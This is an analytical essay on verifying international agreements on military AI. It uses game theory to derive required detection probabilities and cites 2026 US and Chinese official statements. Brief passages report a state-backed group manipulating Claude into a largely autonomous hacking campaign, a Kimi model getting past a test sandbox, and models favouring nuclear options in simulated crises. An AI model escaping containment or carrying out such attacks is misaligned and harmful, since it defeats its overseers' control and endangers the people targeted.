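# Verification as a precondition for international agreements on military AI: what states will demand and why

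## What an agreement on military AI could limit, and what verifying it means

In arms control, states that hold or could build certain weapons agree to limit them. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) defines the term to include agreements on research, development, production, fielding and use, whether they are informal understandings or binding law. Verification is how each party finds out whether the others are keeping to the terms. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) built up decades of practice in verifying limits on missiles and warheads, but there is no comparable record for artificial intelligence (AI). Armed forces are adopting software that picks out targets, steers drones and advises commanders, and no treaty yet limits it specifically.

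### Use, weapons and development

A ban on all military AI is not a serious option. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to nineteenth-century governments renouncing industrialization, because AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses. Proposals are therefore narrower. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), groups arms control measures by the stage of a weapon's life they apply to: access to the underlying technology, development and production, the number of weapons held, and use in war. The AI proposals mostly concern development, the weapon itself, and use.

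A rule on use governs what people do with a technology rather than the technology itself. The standard example is a requirement that a human make any decision to use nuclear weapons or launch a major attack. The United States included a statement on human control over nuclear weapons in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and affirmed the principle jointly with China in 2024. A state would violate this rule through its procedures, for example by feeding the output of an early-warning system directly into its launch orders. Or it might keep an officer who formally gives the order but has thirty seconds to think and nothing to go on except the machine's recommendation. It isn't obvious that this second arrangement breaks the rule, which is a problem for the rule's drafters.

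Limits on weapons concern what a machine may do by itself. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026), an explainer from the Turkish broadcaster, gives the usual definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person activates it, selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. A drone whose pilot chooses the target remotely does not qualify, and some weapons that do qualify contain no AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, also calls for a mix of prohibitions and controls.

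A state could violate such a limit by declaring a drone to be remotely operated but loading it with software that lets it choose its own targets. The legal and illegal versions might look identical on the runway. Even after a strike, public information does not always establish how far humans took part, as A News points out.

Talks on these weapons have gone on for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. In November 2026 its member states met in Geneva and extended the talks by two years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), they undertook to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, after a proposal from seven countries to open negotiations on a rule book failed. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons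 regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will recommend whether the result should be binding. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call in the UN General Assembly's First Committee to negotiate an instrument.

Limits on development apply before any weapon exists. Developers train a large AI model by running huge quantities of data through thousands of specialized chips, often for weeks. Engineers measure the computation this takes, called training compute, in single arithmetical operations (FLOP). An agreement could cap training compute or require states to declare every training run above some threshold. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives two examples of more specific rules, without endorsing either. The first would require developers to stop training a large model once it reaches a set score on a test of offensive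 hacking ability. The second would require them to use specified measures against unintended behavior when training any large model meant for an autonomous weapon.

The most elaborate scheme of this sort is a proposed pause between the United States and China, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses as a test case. Each side would declare its computing capacity, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and training would take place only in audited clusters. The obvious violation would be to operate an undeclared data center, and a subtler one would be to run a larger job in a declared data center than its operator reported. Neither would have to involve the military, since a company can train a general-purpose model that the army adapts later.

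These violations also take different amounts of time. A government can follow a rule on use for ten years and break it in the first hour of a war. Breaking a limit on development takes at least weeks of computation, and any military gain comes afterwards.

### The vocabulary of verification

UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute and a London research center, defines verification as gathering and analyzing information to judge whether parties comply with an agreement. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, written for the US Congress, divides the work into five parts. Treaty language defines what counts as compliance. Monitoring collects data on the other side's forces. Analysts then sort the data and try to clear up ambiguities. Political leaders evaluate what remains and, if they conclude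 that something is wrong, decide how to resolve it. Woolf calls the evaluation essentially political because the data nearly always leave some doubt, and somebody has to decide whether that doubt is tolerable. Two governments could therefore reach different conclusions from the same photographs.

New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear arms, illustrates the whole verification process. The two sides exchanged data, notified each other of changes, hosted inspectors and monitored each other by satellite, and each government judged for itself whether the other was complying.

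Monitoring, the part of verification that collects information, has two forms. The first, unilateral monitoring, needs no help from the state being observed. Under SALT I, the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on strategic arms, each side relied on its own intelligence, such as satellite photographs. Treaties call the technical part of unilateral monitoring "national technical means". Woolf notes that states would run these systems even without a treaty, since they want the intelligence.

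Cooperative monitoring happens only with the permission of the monitored state. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, experts developed detectors that distinguished types of missile by the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses those detectors to illustrate that arms control inspectors have been used to working with a physical quantity that trained people on both sides can measure and agree on.

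Covert defection means secretly breaking an agreement while appearing to comply. Iraq is the standard example. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, and it admitted international inspectors to its declared nuclear sites while pursuing a bomb elsewhere. Baker finds that the inspection system of the time concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to a weapon despite the inspections. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that a violator may even cite its clean record with inspectors as proof of good faith, though they think this is rare.

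A breakout is a violation that produces a military advantage before the other side can respond. Many covert violations never become breakouts, because the secret program fails or someone discovers it early. The nearest nuclear example of a breakout is North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. The example is imperfect because the withdrawal was public and other states had some warning, but no response came in time to keep North Korea from getting the weapon.

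### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to hold back some military AI program. Each then chooses privately whether to restrain itself or to advance. Gan models this choice as a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game theory model of two parties who would both gain from cooperating but are each tempted not to. The four payoffs are C for mutual restraint, T for successful cheating, R for an open race, and S for being cheated.

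| | B restrains itself | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A gets C, B gets C (mutual restraint) | A gets S (being cheated), B gets T (successful cheating) |
| **A advances** | A gets T (successful cheating), B gets S (being cheated) | A gets R, B gets R (open race) |

Each state ranks T above C, C above R, and R above S. A does better by advancing whatever B does, because it gets T instead of C if B restrains itself, and R instead of S if B advances. The same is true for B, so both advance and end up with R, although both would have preferred C.

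Signing an agreement changes none of these payoffs. A government that plans to cheat will sign as readily as one that doesn't, because it wants the other side to hold back. Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal status has had little effect on whether it succeeds. States used poison gas in the First World War despite a treaty, while some informal arrangements have lasted. On their reading, governments hold back mostly because they fear that a rival will respond in kind. They cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

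That mechanism depends on the rival noticing the violation, because a state can't respond to something it hasn't detected. Soldiers know when the enemy has gassed them, but a rival may not know about a training run in an undeclared data center.

Verification addresses this gap. If A discovers B's secret advance early enough and restarts its own program, B gets R instead of T. B would then have done better to comply, since C is better than R. A's threat to restart is believable because once B has advanced, A prefers R to S. Discovery that comes too late does not help A, and how likely discovery must be to deter B depends on the size of the payoffs. Even good monitoring does not guarantee restraint. In Gan's model, a race remains possible because two states that each expect the other to advance will both advance.

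T need not rank above C. A government might come to believe that racing ahead with a very powerful system could end in disaster for itself too. In Gan's model, each payoff shrinks as the chance of catastrophe grows, so a large enough danger from a lone advance would push T below C. The prisoner's dilemma would then become an assurance game, in which each state prefers to restrain itself if the other does. Baker allows for either game in explaining why weak monitoring invites defection. An assurance game is more favorable to agreements, but an unverified promise still offers limited reassurance. Being cheated remains the worst outcome, so a government that doubts its rival will advance out of caution. And a rival that has already decided to advance still gains if its promise is believed, because T is higher than R.

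Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states don't simply let each other inspect because access to their territory may expose secrets useful to an enemy. Fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why agreements fail, since a state can prove its compliance by giving the other side enough access.

### Desirability and feasibility

Lamberth and Scharre divide the conditions for successful arms control into two groups. The first, desirability, is whether states want the limit at all. States weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", Lamberth and Scharre's term for the suffering it causes, its indiscriminate effects, or its threat to political and military stability. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but the nuclear powers have kept them because they are so much more useful, while states have largely given up chemical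 weapons.

Feasibility is whether states that want a limit can make it hold, and it depends on four things:

- Clarity about what the limit forbids. Before the First World War states had outlawed gas released from projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres without breaking the letter of the rule.
- The ability to comply. British and German restraint over bombing cities collapsed after German aircraft bombed central London by mistake in August 1940.
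- The ability to verify that others comply.
- The number of countries whose consent the agreement needs. Fewer is easier.

Verification is thus one condition among several, though Lamberth and Scharre call the ability to verify essential to an agreement's long-term success. In the same article, they list successful treaties with no formal verification regime, such as the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. These claims are compatible because states can verify compliance without a corps of inspectors. The mine and cluster-munition treaties require members to be open about destroying their stockpiles, and SALT I relied on satellites. CNAS says a formal regime is needed mainly for weapons that states can develop in secret, such as nuclear and chemical arms. Much of military AI seems to belong in that group.

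The division also helps avoid blaming verification for every failure. Activists at the Geneva talks of November 2026 accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and the Los Angeles Times described both as wanting more freedom to develop such weapons. If that is right, the obstacle was desirability, and better inspection technology would not have removed it. The two headings overlap, though, because the more valuable a weapon is, the more a state loses if a rival secretly keeps it, and so the more proof the state will want before giving up its own.

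States usually compete in military technology with no formal or informal limits, according to CNAS, so they seldom get as far as negotiating over inspections. Coe and Vaynman point out that this is stranger than the existence of war, because war is uncommon, while arming happens everywhere and took about 2.2 percent of world output in 2016. They trace the failure of arms control in three long rivalries (Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the two superpowers) that together account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. Even in the Cold War, the best-documented period of arms control, they find that most agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor unilaterally. Existing treaties are therefore a skewed sample, drawn from cases where states wanted restraint and could find an acceptable way to check it. Anyone who reasons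 from them to AI has to allow for all the limits that states never agreed or never discussed.

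## Why governments expect a rival's secret AI advantage to be costly

If a state keeps a promise that its rival secretly breaks, its loss depends on how valuable military AI is. Officials in Washington and Beijing consider it very valuable. On November 20, 2026, the day after he met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Frudd (2026), reporting for The Epoch Times, also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States was ahead in the race and "must stay ahead". RedState's *Trump: Globalists Will Never Control 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a September speech to the UN General Assembly in which Trump used nearly the same words as he did in November.

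Chinese officials talk less about winning, but they treat AI as just as important. Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's intelligence service and secret police. In an article dated September 13, 2026, he calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition" (translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). In April, he had already described AI's military uses as a key front in that competition, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

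In its five-year plan for 2026–30, the Chinese government promises to "fast-track" the development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and of ways to counter them. It also promises to help the armed forces adopt advanced civilian technology (*Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, English translation by EUCLERA). Foreign governments therefore have reason to count a Chinese company's breakthrough as a possible military gain.

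Speeches are weak evidence of belief, because the speakers want something from them. Trump was arguing against regulation, and Chen was arguing for tighter state supervision of AI, which would presumably give his own ministry more to do. Purchase requests and plans for new commands are stronger evidence. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines thousands of purchase requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and concludes that the military is seeking AI for every domain of warfare. In September 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. These requests and plans show what the two militaries want, but not whether the equipment works.

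### The uses that carry the value

**Intelligence analysis.** Armed forces collect more images, intercepts and sensor readings than their analysts can examine. The Chinese purchase requests include software for combining data from different sources and getting more out of sensors. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, covers articles in the military's official newspaper whose writers hope such software will produce intelligence reports and predict changes on the battlefield. If a rival secretly gained this ability, a state might not notice that its own submarines or missile launchers had become easier to find.

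Targeting and decision-support software proposes what to strike or sets out courses of action for a commander. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, cites the American and Israeli war against Iran when discussing this use of AI. He argues that the side whose algorithms sense more finely, judge more accurately and strike more precisely will hold the initiative, and that AI is moving from a supporting role in war to a key one. The war is a poor test of that claim, because the United States and Israel already had large advantages over Iran without AI. But Chen's view matters even if it is wrong, because he advises the government that would have to accept a limit on military AI.

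**Command and control** carries information up to commanders and orders down to units. The five-year plan calls for combining military networks and data into "an intelligent military system". The hoped-for gain is mostly speed. If one side can go from a radar contact to an order in a minute and the other needs ten, the slower side will keep responding to a situation that has already changed.

Autonomous drones can keep fighting after jamming cuts their radio links, and one operator can supervise many of them. War on the Rocks (2026), an American strategy publication, lists autonomous movement and target acquisition among the potentially transformative uses of AI, and cites recent fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East as demonstrations of AI tools in combat. Because the advantage lies in the software, it might stay hidden until a war.

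Public evidence is most concrete for cyber operations, although much of it comes from companies describing their own products. In September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had manipulated Anthropic's model Claude into attacking about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. SpaceWar reports Anthropic's estimate that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's activity without human direction. That figure measures how much labor the attackers saved, not how many break-ins succeeded or how much damage they did.

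In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model it said had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, some of them decades old. Chen's September article named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. A government cannot repair a flaw it hasn't found, so a rival with a better secret model could stockpile ways to break into that government's power grid or military networks.

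It is less clear how much this has changed actual conflict. CFR's *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* describes the 2025 campaign as the start of a new era in cyber warfare. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that leading models could reshape cyber operations within months. Reports of software flaws have since reached record levels, but Martin (2026) writes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that nobody has yet observed a matching rise in attacks.

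### If a lead is decisive and lasting

Governments can accept all of this and still disagree about how much a lead would be worth. Trump's slogan expresses the most extreme view, that whoever gets ahead wins for good. On that view, a state that honored an agreement while its rival cheated would permanently lose its position.

A country could keep its lead in AI by using it to hold others back. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, backed limits on selling advanced chips to China in order to widen the American lead. Chen describes the same mechanism from the other side. He accuses unnamed countries of using their head start in AI to impose technology controls, monopolize industry standards and keep their software closed.

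RedState, a partisan site, counts 376 AI data centers in China and at least 4,767 in the United States. The gap is real but hard to interpret, because a count of buildings doesn't show how many chips each one holds or whether those chips are used for military work. Trump has doubted that withholding chips would keep China behind. He said in the November briefing reported in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) that if American firms don't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves."

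It is harder to defend the claim that an AI advantage would be decisive than the claim that it would last. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a lead in AI could settle a conflict between them only if it let one side disarm or paralyze the other before it could retaliate. None of the public evidence about current uses comes close to showing that. War on the Rocks describes the future military advantages of AI as deeply uncertain, which means a government can't rule out that a lead would be decisive, even if it can't show that it would be.

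### If rivals soon copy it

A second view is that an AI advantage is useful but short-lived, because rivals catch up. The honest state might suffer a damaging series of cyberattacks or a bad few months in a war, but it would recover its position once it caught up.

Chinese companies say they are already catching up. The Beijing firm Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) claims that its GLM-5.2 model matches Mythos at finding software flaws for about a sixth of the cost. Realtid's *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig* mentions that the American company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyze a break-in in July 2026. Anthropic had introduced Mythos in April, so if Zhipu's claim is right, the Chinese model followed within about four months. Chinese laboratories also favor open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so other states could gain such an ability without training a model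 themselves.

The evidence for that lag is a seller's claim about its own product, which Western firms had not confirmed when Kıbrıs Manşet's *Çin, yapay zeka tabanlı "siber nükleer silahı" olduğunu iddia etti* (2026) reported it. Some security specialists suspected that the claim was meant to deter the United States. There is also evidence that Chinese developers still depend on American models. Anthropic has accused Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer with a model said to rival the best American ones, of passing its users' queries to Claude. Moonshot would have less reason to do that if it were confident that its own model was as good, although there could be other explanations.

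A state may also lag further behind a secret model than public models lag behind each other. One way to catch up is to train a model on a better model's answers. The Next Web reports that American officials worry Chinese firms do this. It works because rivals can use the better model. If a cheating state kept a military model on a closed network, its rival would have no answers to train on and might not know the model existed. So a government could believe that commercial leads last only a few months and still expect a secret military lead to last much longer.

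Even a temporary lead could harm rivals, because a state that expected to lose its advantage in six months would have a reason to use it before then.

### If the technology endangers its owner

The third belief is that a powerful military AI system could harm the state that builds it, through an error in a crisis or because its operators lose control. A rival's cheating would then expose the honest state to accidents in a program it knew nothing about and had no chance to make safer. Such accidents could also harm the cheater, which can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

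Both governments have said things that fit this view. When Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi in November 2026, he said of super intelligence that "it may be too super", but gave no details of the guardrails. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (魏, 周 and colleagues, 2026), written for the state news agency Xinhua, describes a speech that July in which Xi called for AI to remain always under human control. China's internet regulator had gone further in 2024, writing in a safety framework that it could not rule out future AI systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and seeking power.

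The evidence that AI makes errors is more immediate than the evidence that governments could lose control of it. War on the Rocks reports that a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. It also cites research in which some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, leaned toward nuclear options in simulated crises. Realtid notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model got past a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing software, at Britain's AI Security Institute. That is a warning sign about control, but far less serious than a military system acting against its own government.

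Neither government acts as though this danger outweighs the others. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that Trump called AI almost entirely good at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen and rejected anything that would restrain it. Chinese officials have accused American companies of exaggerating the dangers.

When CNBC asked Bessent how Washington could work with China to limit military AI and still win the race, he said the two were very different matters and that keeping a human involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". A government can evidently hold the third belief about launching an attack and the first about developing the technology, so it might readily accept a rule on use while refusing any limit on training.

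### Why the worst plausible loss governs

No government knows which of these beliefs is right. It still has to decide how much proof to ask for, and a small chance of a very large loss can dominate that decision. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rival's secret lead would be decisive and would cost it 1,000 units of whatever it values. It gives the other 95 percent to a temporary lead that would cost it 10. (The numbers are invented.) Its expected loss from being cheated is

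0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 10 = 59.5.

A decisive lead, which the government considers unlikely, accounts for 50 of those 59.5 units. If its analysts halve the chance of such a lead to 2.5 percent, the expected loss falls to 34.75, and the decisive lead still accounts for 25 of it. To bring the expected loss near 10, the analysts would have to persuade the government that a decisive lead is almost impossible, which nobody can do on present evidence.

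Governments may be even more cautious than this arithmetic implies. An insurance company can offset losses in bad years with profits in good ones, but a state can't do this if it permanently loses its position. A cautious leader might therefore plan for the worst outcome that advisers consider plausible and give little weight to its exact probability.

Beijing's reaction to Mythos seems to follow this reasoning. Chen treated the American models' capabilities as a serious risk in themselves, without claiming that anyone had used the models against China. Officials in Beijing had voiced similar worries before an earlier meeting between Trump and Xi, according to OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*.

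Governments also differ in what they count as a loss. The first danger listed by Chen, China's security minister, is that hostile forces could use AI to spread rumors and fabricated recordings that threaten the Communist Party's rule. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a New York Times report in Spanish, contrasts this with the American debate, where the leading fear is that AI might escape human control. An American negotiator who estimated China's likely losses from the military balance alone would miss this political danger.

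The rule about worst losses has a limit, because different worst losses can call for opposite policies. A government that fears a decisive Chinese or American lead will want to keep racing unless it gets very strong proof of restraint, while one that fears catastrophe from its own program has a reason to stop even if the proof is poor. Which fear prevails depends on what leaders find plausible, and so far those in Washington and Beijing have found a decisive lead by their rival more plausible than a catastrophe from their own program. These beliefs set the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, above all S, the payoff of being cheated.

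### What leader and follower want from the same limit

An agreement that treats both sides identically can still favor one of them. If the leading state trains its largest models with 10 units of computation and the follower uses 4, a cap of 10 units for both would stop the leader where it is and let the follower catch up, which gives the leader reason to dislike it. The follower has reason to dislike a freeze at current amounts, because the gap would remain for as long as the freeze lasted.

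Both governments have voiced these suspicions. Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI* reports that after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Trump complained that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead, and said that a leader doesn't open up access to its work. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times interpreted Amodei's call for slower AI development and tighter chip controls as a plan to contain Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026). Depending on how negotiators wrote it, a limit could let China catch up, as Trump feared, or prevent it from doing so, as the newspaper feared.

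The same violation would also hurt the two sides differently. If the follower secretly trained with 20 units under the cap of 10, the leader would lose the lead it already had, after giving up its chance to stay ahead. If the leader cheated in the same way, the follower would believe it had caught up while it was at half the leader's level. It would lose the parity it had signed for, and it would have spent years planning its defense around a balance that didn't exist.

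States also differ in what they would get without an agreement. A leader confident of winning an open race gains little from restraint, and even a small risk of being cheated could cancel that gain. A follower that expects to stay behind should find a cap more attractive, unless it thinks it is about to catch up. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, has called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and argued that such a weapon can't remain only in other people's hands. A government that agreed with him would want its own version before discussing limits.

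The size of the gap is disputed. Trump says the United States is ahead "by a lot", while Zhipu claims to have caught up in one important skill. If each government overestimates its own prospects, both may prefer to race.

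## How the stakes set the required chance of detection

A government that fears a ruinous loss wants more proof than one that fears a setback, and the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma are enough to calculate how much more. Krass posed the question "how much is enough?" in the subtitle of *Verification*, his book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. One answer is the required detection probability, the lowest chance of timely discovery at which cheating no longer benefits the cheater. The state that fears being cheated makes a separate calculation and may want a much higher chance of detection.

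### When cheating stops paying

Suppose A is complying with an agreement, and B can either comply too, for a payoff of C, or advance in secret. Let p be the probability that A discovers the advance while a response can still help. Discovery leaves B with R, the payoff of an open race, and otherwise B gets T, the payoff of successful cheating. On average the secret advance is worth

p × R + (1 − p) × T.

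B has no reason to cheat when this comes to C or less. Solving for p gives

p ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

The top of the fraction is what B gains by cheating successfully instead of complying. The bottom is the difference between B's payoff if it gets away with cheating and its payoff if it gets caught. Both depend only on B's payoffs, so the harm A would suffer has no effect on whether B is tempted to cheat.

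Gan sets C at 2.5, T at 3.2, R at 1.0 and S, the payoff of being cheated, at 0.6. The required detection probability is then 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent. At that probability, a secret program would escape notice about two times out of three, but B would still do no better by starting one, because it would gain only 0.7 if the program stayed secret and would lose 1.5 if it were discovered.

To calculate the payoffs, Gan values a country's survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and assumes the two countries split control equally unless one of them breaks out. Developing the technology subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything of value is 10 percent if neither side advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Successful cheating is therefore worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, and mutual restraint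 is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

Gan's paper is a preprint, and Gan states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the 32 percent is not an estimate about the United States and China. The formula is more dependable than the number because it is a few lines of algebra, and readers who disagree with Gan's payoffs can substitute their own.

The payoff most in dispute is T. The table keeps C at 2.5 and R at 1.0 and raises T to 10 and then to 50. (Gan doesn't use these two values, which are invented to show how the formula behaves.)

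| Successful cheating (T) | Gain over complying (T − C) | Required detection probability | Highest tolerable chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.7 | 32% | 68% |
| 10 | 7.5 | 83% | 17% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 97% | 3% |

The last column equals (C − R) / (T − R), so it shrinks in proportion as the prize grows. The required chance of detection never reaches 100 percent, however large T gets. But raising it from 83 to 97 percent is harder than it looks, because inspectors can then miss only one violation in 33 instead of one in six.

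This bears on a dispute about the arms treaties of the 1970s. *The Verification Issue*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, complained that the relaxed standards of that era rested partly on an assumption that the mere possibility of detection deterred violations. That assumption is not far wrong when T is 3.2, but it is badly wrong when T is 50, so the two sides could disagree about the treaty even if they agreed on what satellites could detect.

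### What else moves the number

The table raises T while holding everything else fixed, which is a stronger assumption than it seems. In Gan's construction, C and R also include control, because countries that both comply or both race each get half of it. If control were worth 40 instead of 4, T would rise to 32, but C would rise to 18.7 and R to 11.8, so the required detection probability would be 66 percent. The requirement would stay below 70 percent however valuable control became, because a state that complied would still get half of that value.

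The required chance of detection reaches 90 percent or more only if having the technology alone is worth far more than twice as much as sharing it. A lead that let one side disarm the other would be worth that much, but a lead that brought faster intelligence analysis or better drones probably would not. So a government can think military AI enormously important and still need only a moderate chance of detection, provided it doesn't think a sole owner could use it to defeat its rivals decisively.

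Penalties for cheating also lower the required chance of detection. If a cheater caught at a T of 10 lost 5 units through sanctions, on top of falling back to the open race, the requirement would drop from 83 to 54 percent. But other states would have to be willing to impose those sanctions. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, a preprint from the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, mentions the political difficulty of punishing perceived violations as one reason some specialists were then losing interest in strict verification.

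False accusations raise the required chance of detection. Gan assumes that every finding of a violation is true, but Weissenberger models an inspector who must choose how sensitive to make an instrument, such as a seismic station that checks a limit on nuclear tests. A more sensitive setting catches more violations but also accuses more innocent partners, which makes compliance worth less. Suppose that one complying state in ten faces a false charge and that the charge sets off an open race. With Gan's payoffs, complying is then worth 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.35, and the required detection probability rises from 32 to 39 percent. Each further increase of ten percentage points in the rate of false charges adds about seven points to the required probability.

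Evidence of a violation comes in degrees, and *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* criticizes the habit of speaking as though a system either detects a violation or doesn't. For the formula to work, p has to be the chance that A finds evidence strong enough to make it restart its program. If an analyst has a well-founded suspicion but the cabinet declines to act on it, B still gets T.

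These calculations belong to a decades-old line of research. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party is meeting a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking. *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) identifies several paradoxes in such games, including that states will use better verification technology less often. One possible reason is that with better technology, A needs fewer inspections to reach the required 32 percent chance of detection. A must inspect on 64 percent of occasions if a single inspection catches a violation half the time, but on only 40 percent if it catches one 80 percent of the time.

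Once B is complying, however, each inspection costs A money and finds nothing, so A is tempted to skip it, and B may expect A to do so. *Compliance Quantified*, by Avenhaus and Canty, models verification with statistics and game theory. Its chapter *Inspector Leadership* (1996) addresses this temptation by having the inspector credibly announce its strategy in advance. A treaty that fixes the number of inspections has a similar effect, because B then faces a known risk and doesn't have to guess how diligent A will be next year.

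### What the possible victim needs

A state deciding whether to sign has to consider the possibility that its rival will cheat anyway. Let q be the probability that A gives to this. If B complies, A gets C. If B cheats and A finds out in time, A gets R, and if A doesn't find out it gets S. By refusing to sign, A gets R for certain. Signing is at least as good as refusing when

(1 − q) × C + q × [p × R + (1 − p) × S] ≥ R,

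which simplifies to

(1 − q)(C − R) ≥ q(1 − p)(R − S).

The left side is what A gains from restraint, multiplied by the chance that B complies. The right side is what A loses from being cheated, compared with racing, multiplied by the chance that B cheats undetected.

With a suspicion of 20 percent and Gan's payoffs, the left side is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Without monitoring, the right side is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so A should sign, because being cheated, at 0.6, is barely worse than racing, at 1.0. If S is −20 and everything else stays the same, the right side becomes 4.2 × (1 − p). A can then accept a chance of escape no higher than 1.2 / 4.2, or about 29 percent, so it needs a detection probability of at least about 71 percent.

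The next table gives the detection probability A would need at other levels of suspicion and loss, with C still at 2.5 and R still at 1.0. Only the S value of 0.6 comes from Gan.

| A's suspicion that B will cheat | S = 0.6 | S = −20 | S = −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 72% |
| 20% | none | 71% | 94% |
| 50% | none | 93% | 99% |

Lower suspicion can offset a larger possible loss. A government with 5 percent suspicion and a possible loss of about 100 units needs nearly the same monitoring as one with 20 percent suspicion and a possible loss of about 20. Diplomats can therefore reduce the demand for inspections without changing the technology by improving relations with a rival, although relations would have to improve a great deal where the possible loss is largest.

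The invented government in the previous section expected to lose 59.5 units if it was cheated. If that is the difference between R and S, in the same units as Gan's payoffs, then at a suspicion of 20 percent the government wants a 90 percent chance of detection. Halving the chance of a decisive lead would lower the required chance of detection only to 83 percent.

The entries that require no detection should be read with care, because a suspicion of 20 percent makes sense only if A is unsure what B wants. If A knows B's payoffs exactly, it can work out whether the monitoring is enough to deter B, and it has no use for intermediate suspicion. For example, if B's payoffs are Gan's and there is no monitoring, B does better by cheating, so a suspicion of 20 percent would be too low.

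Weissenberger represents that doubt with three kinds of partner. A complier keeps the agreement regardless of monitoring, a violator always breaks it, and a deterrable partner would like to cheat but won't if the chance of detection is high enough. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is a complier, 20 percent that it is a violator, and 50 percent that it is deterrable with Gan's payoffs. If the chance of detection is below 32 percent, the deterrable partner cheats along with the violator, so A's suspicion should be 70 percent. Above 32 percent, only the violator cheats, and A's suspicion falls to 20 percent. With S at −20, however, A still needs a 71 percent chance of detection before it will sign. The additional monitoring deters nobody, but A needs it to catch B if B is a violator.

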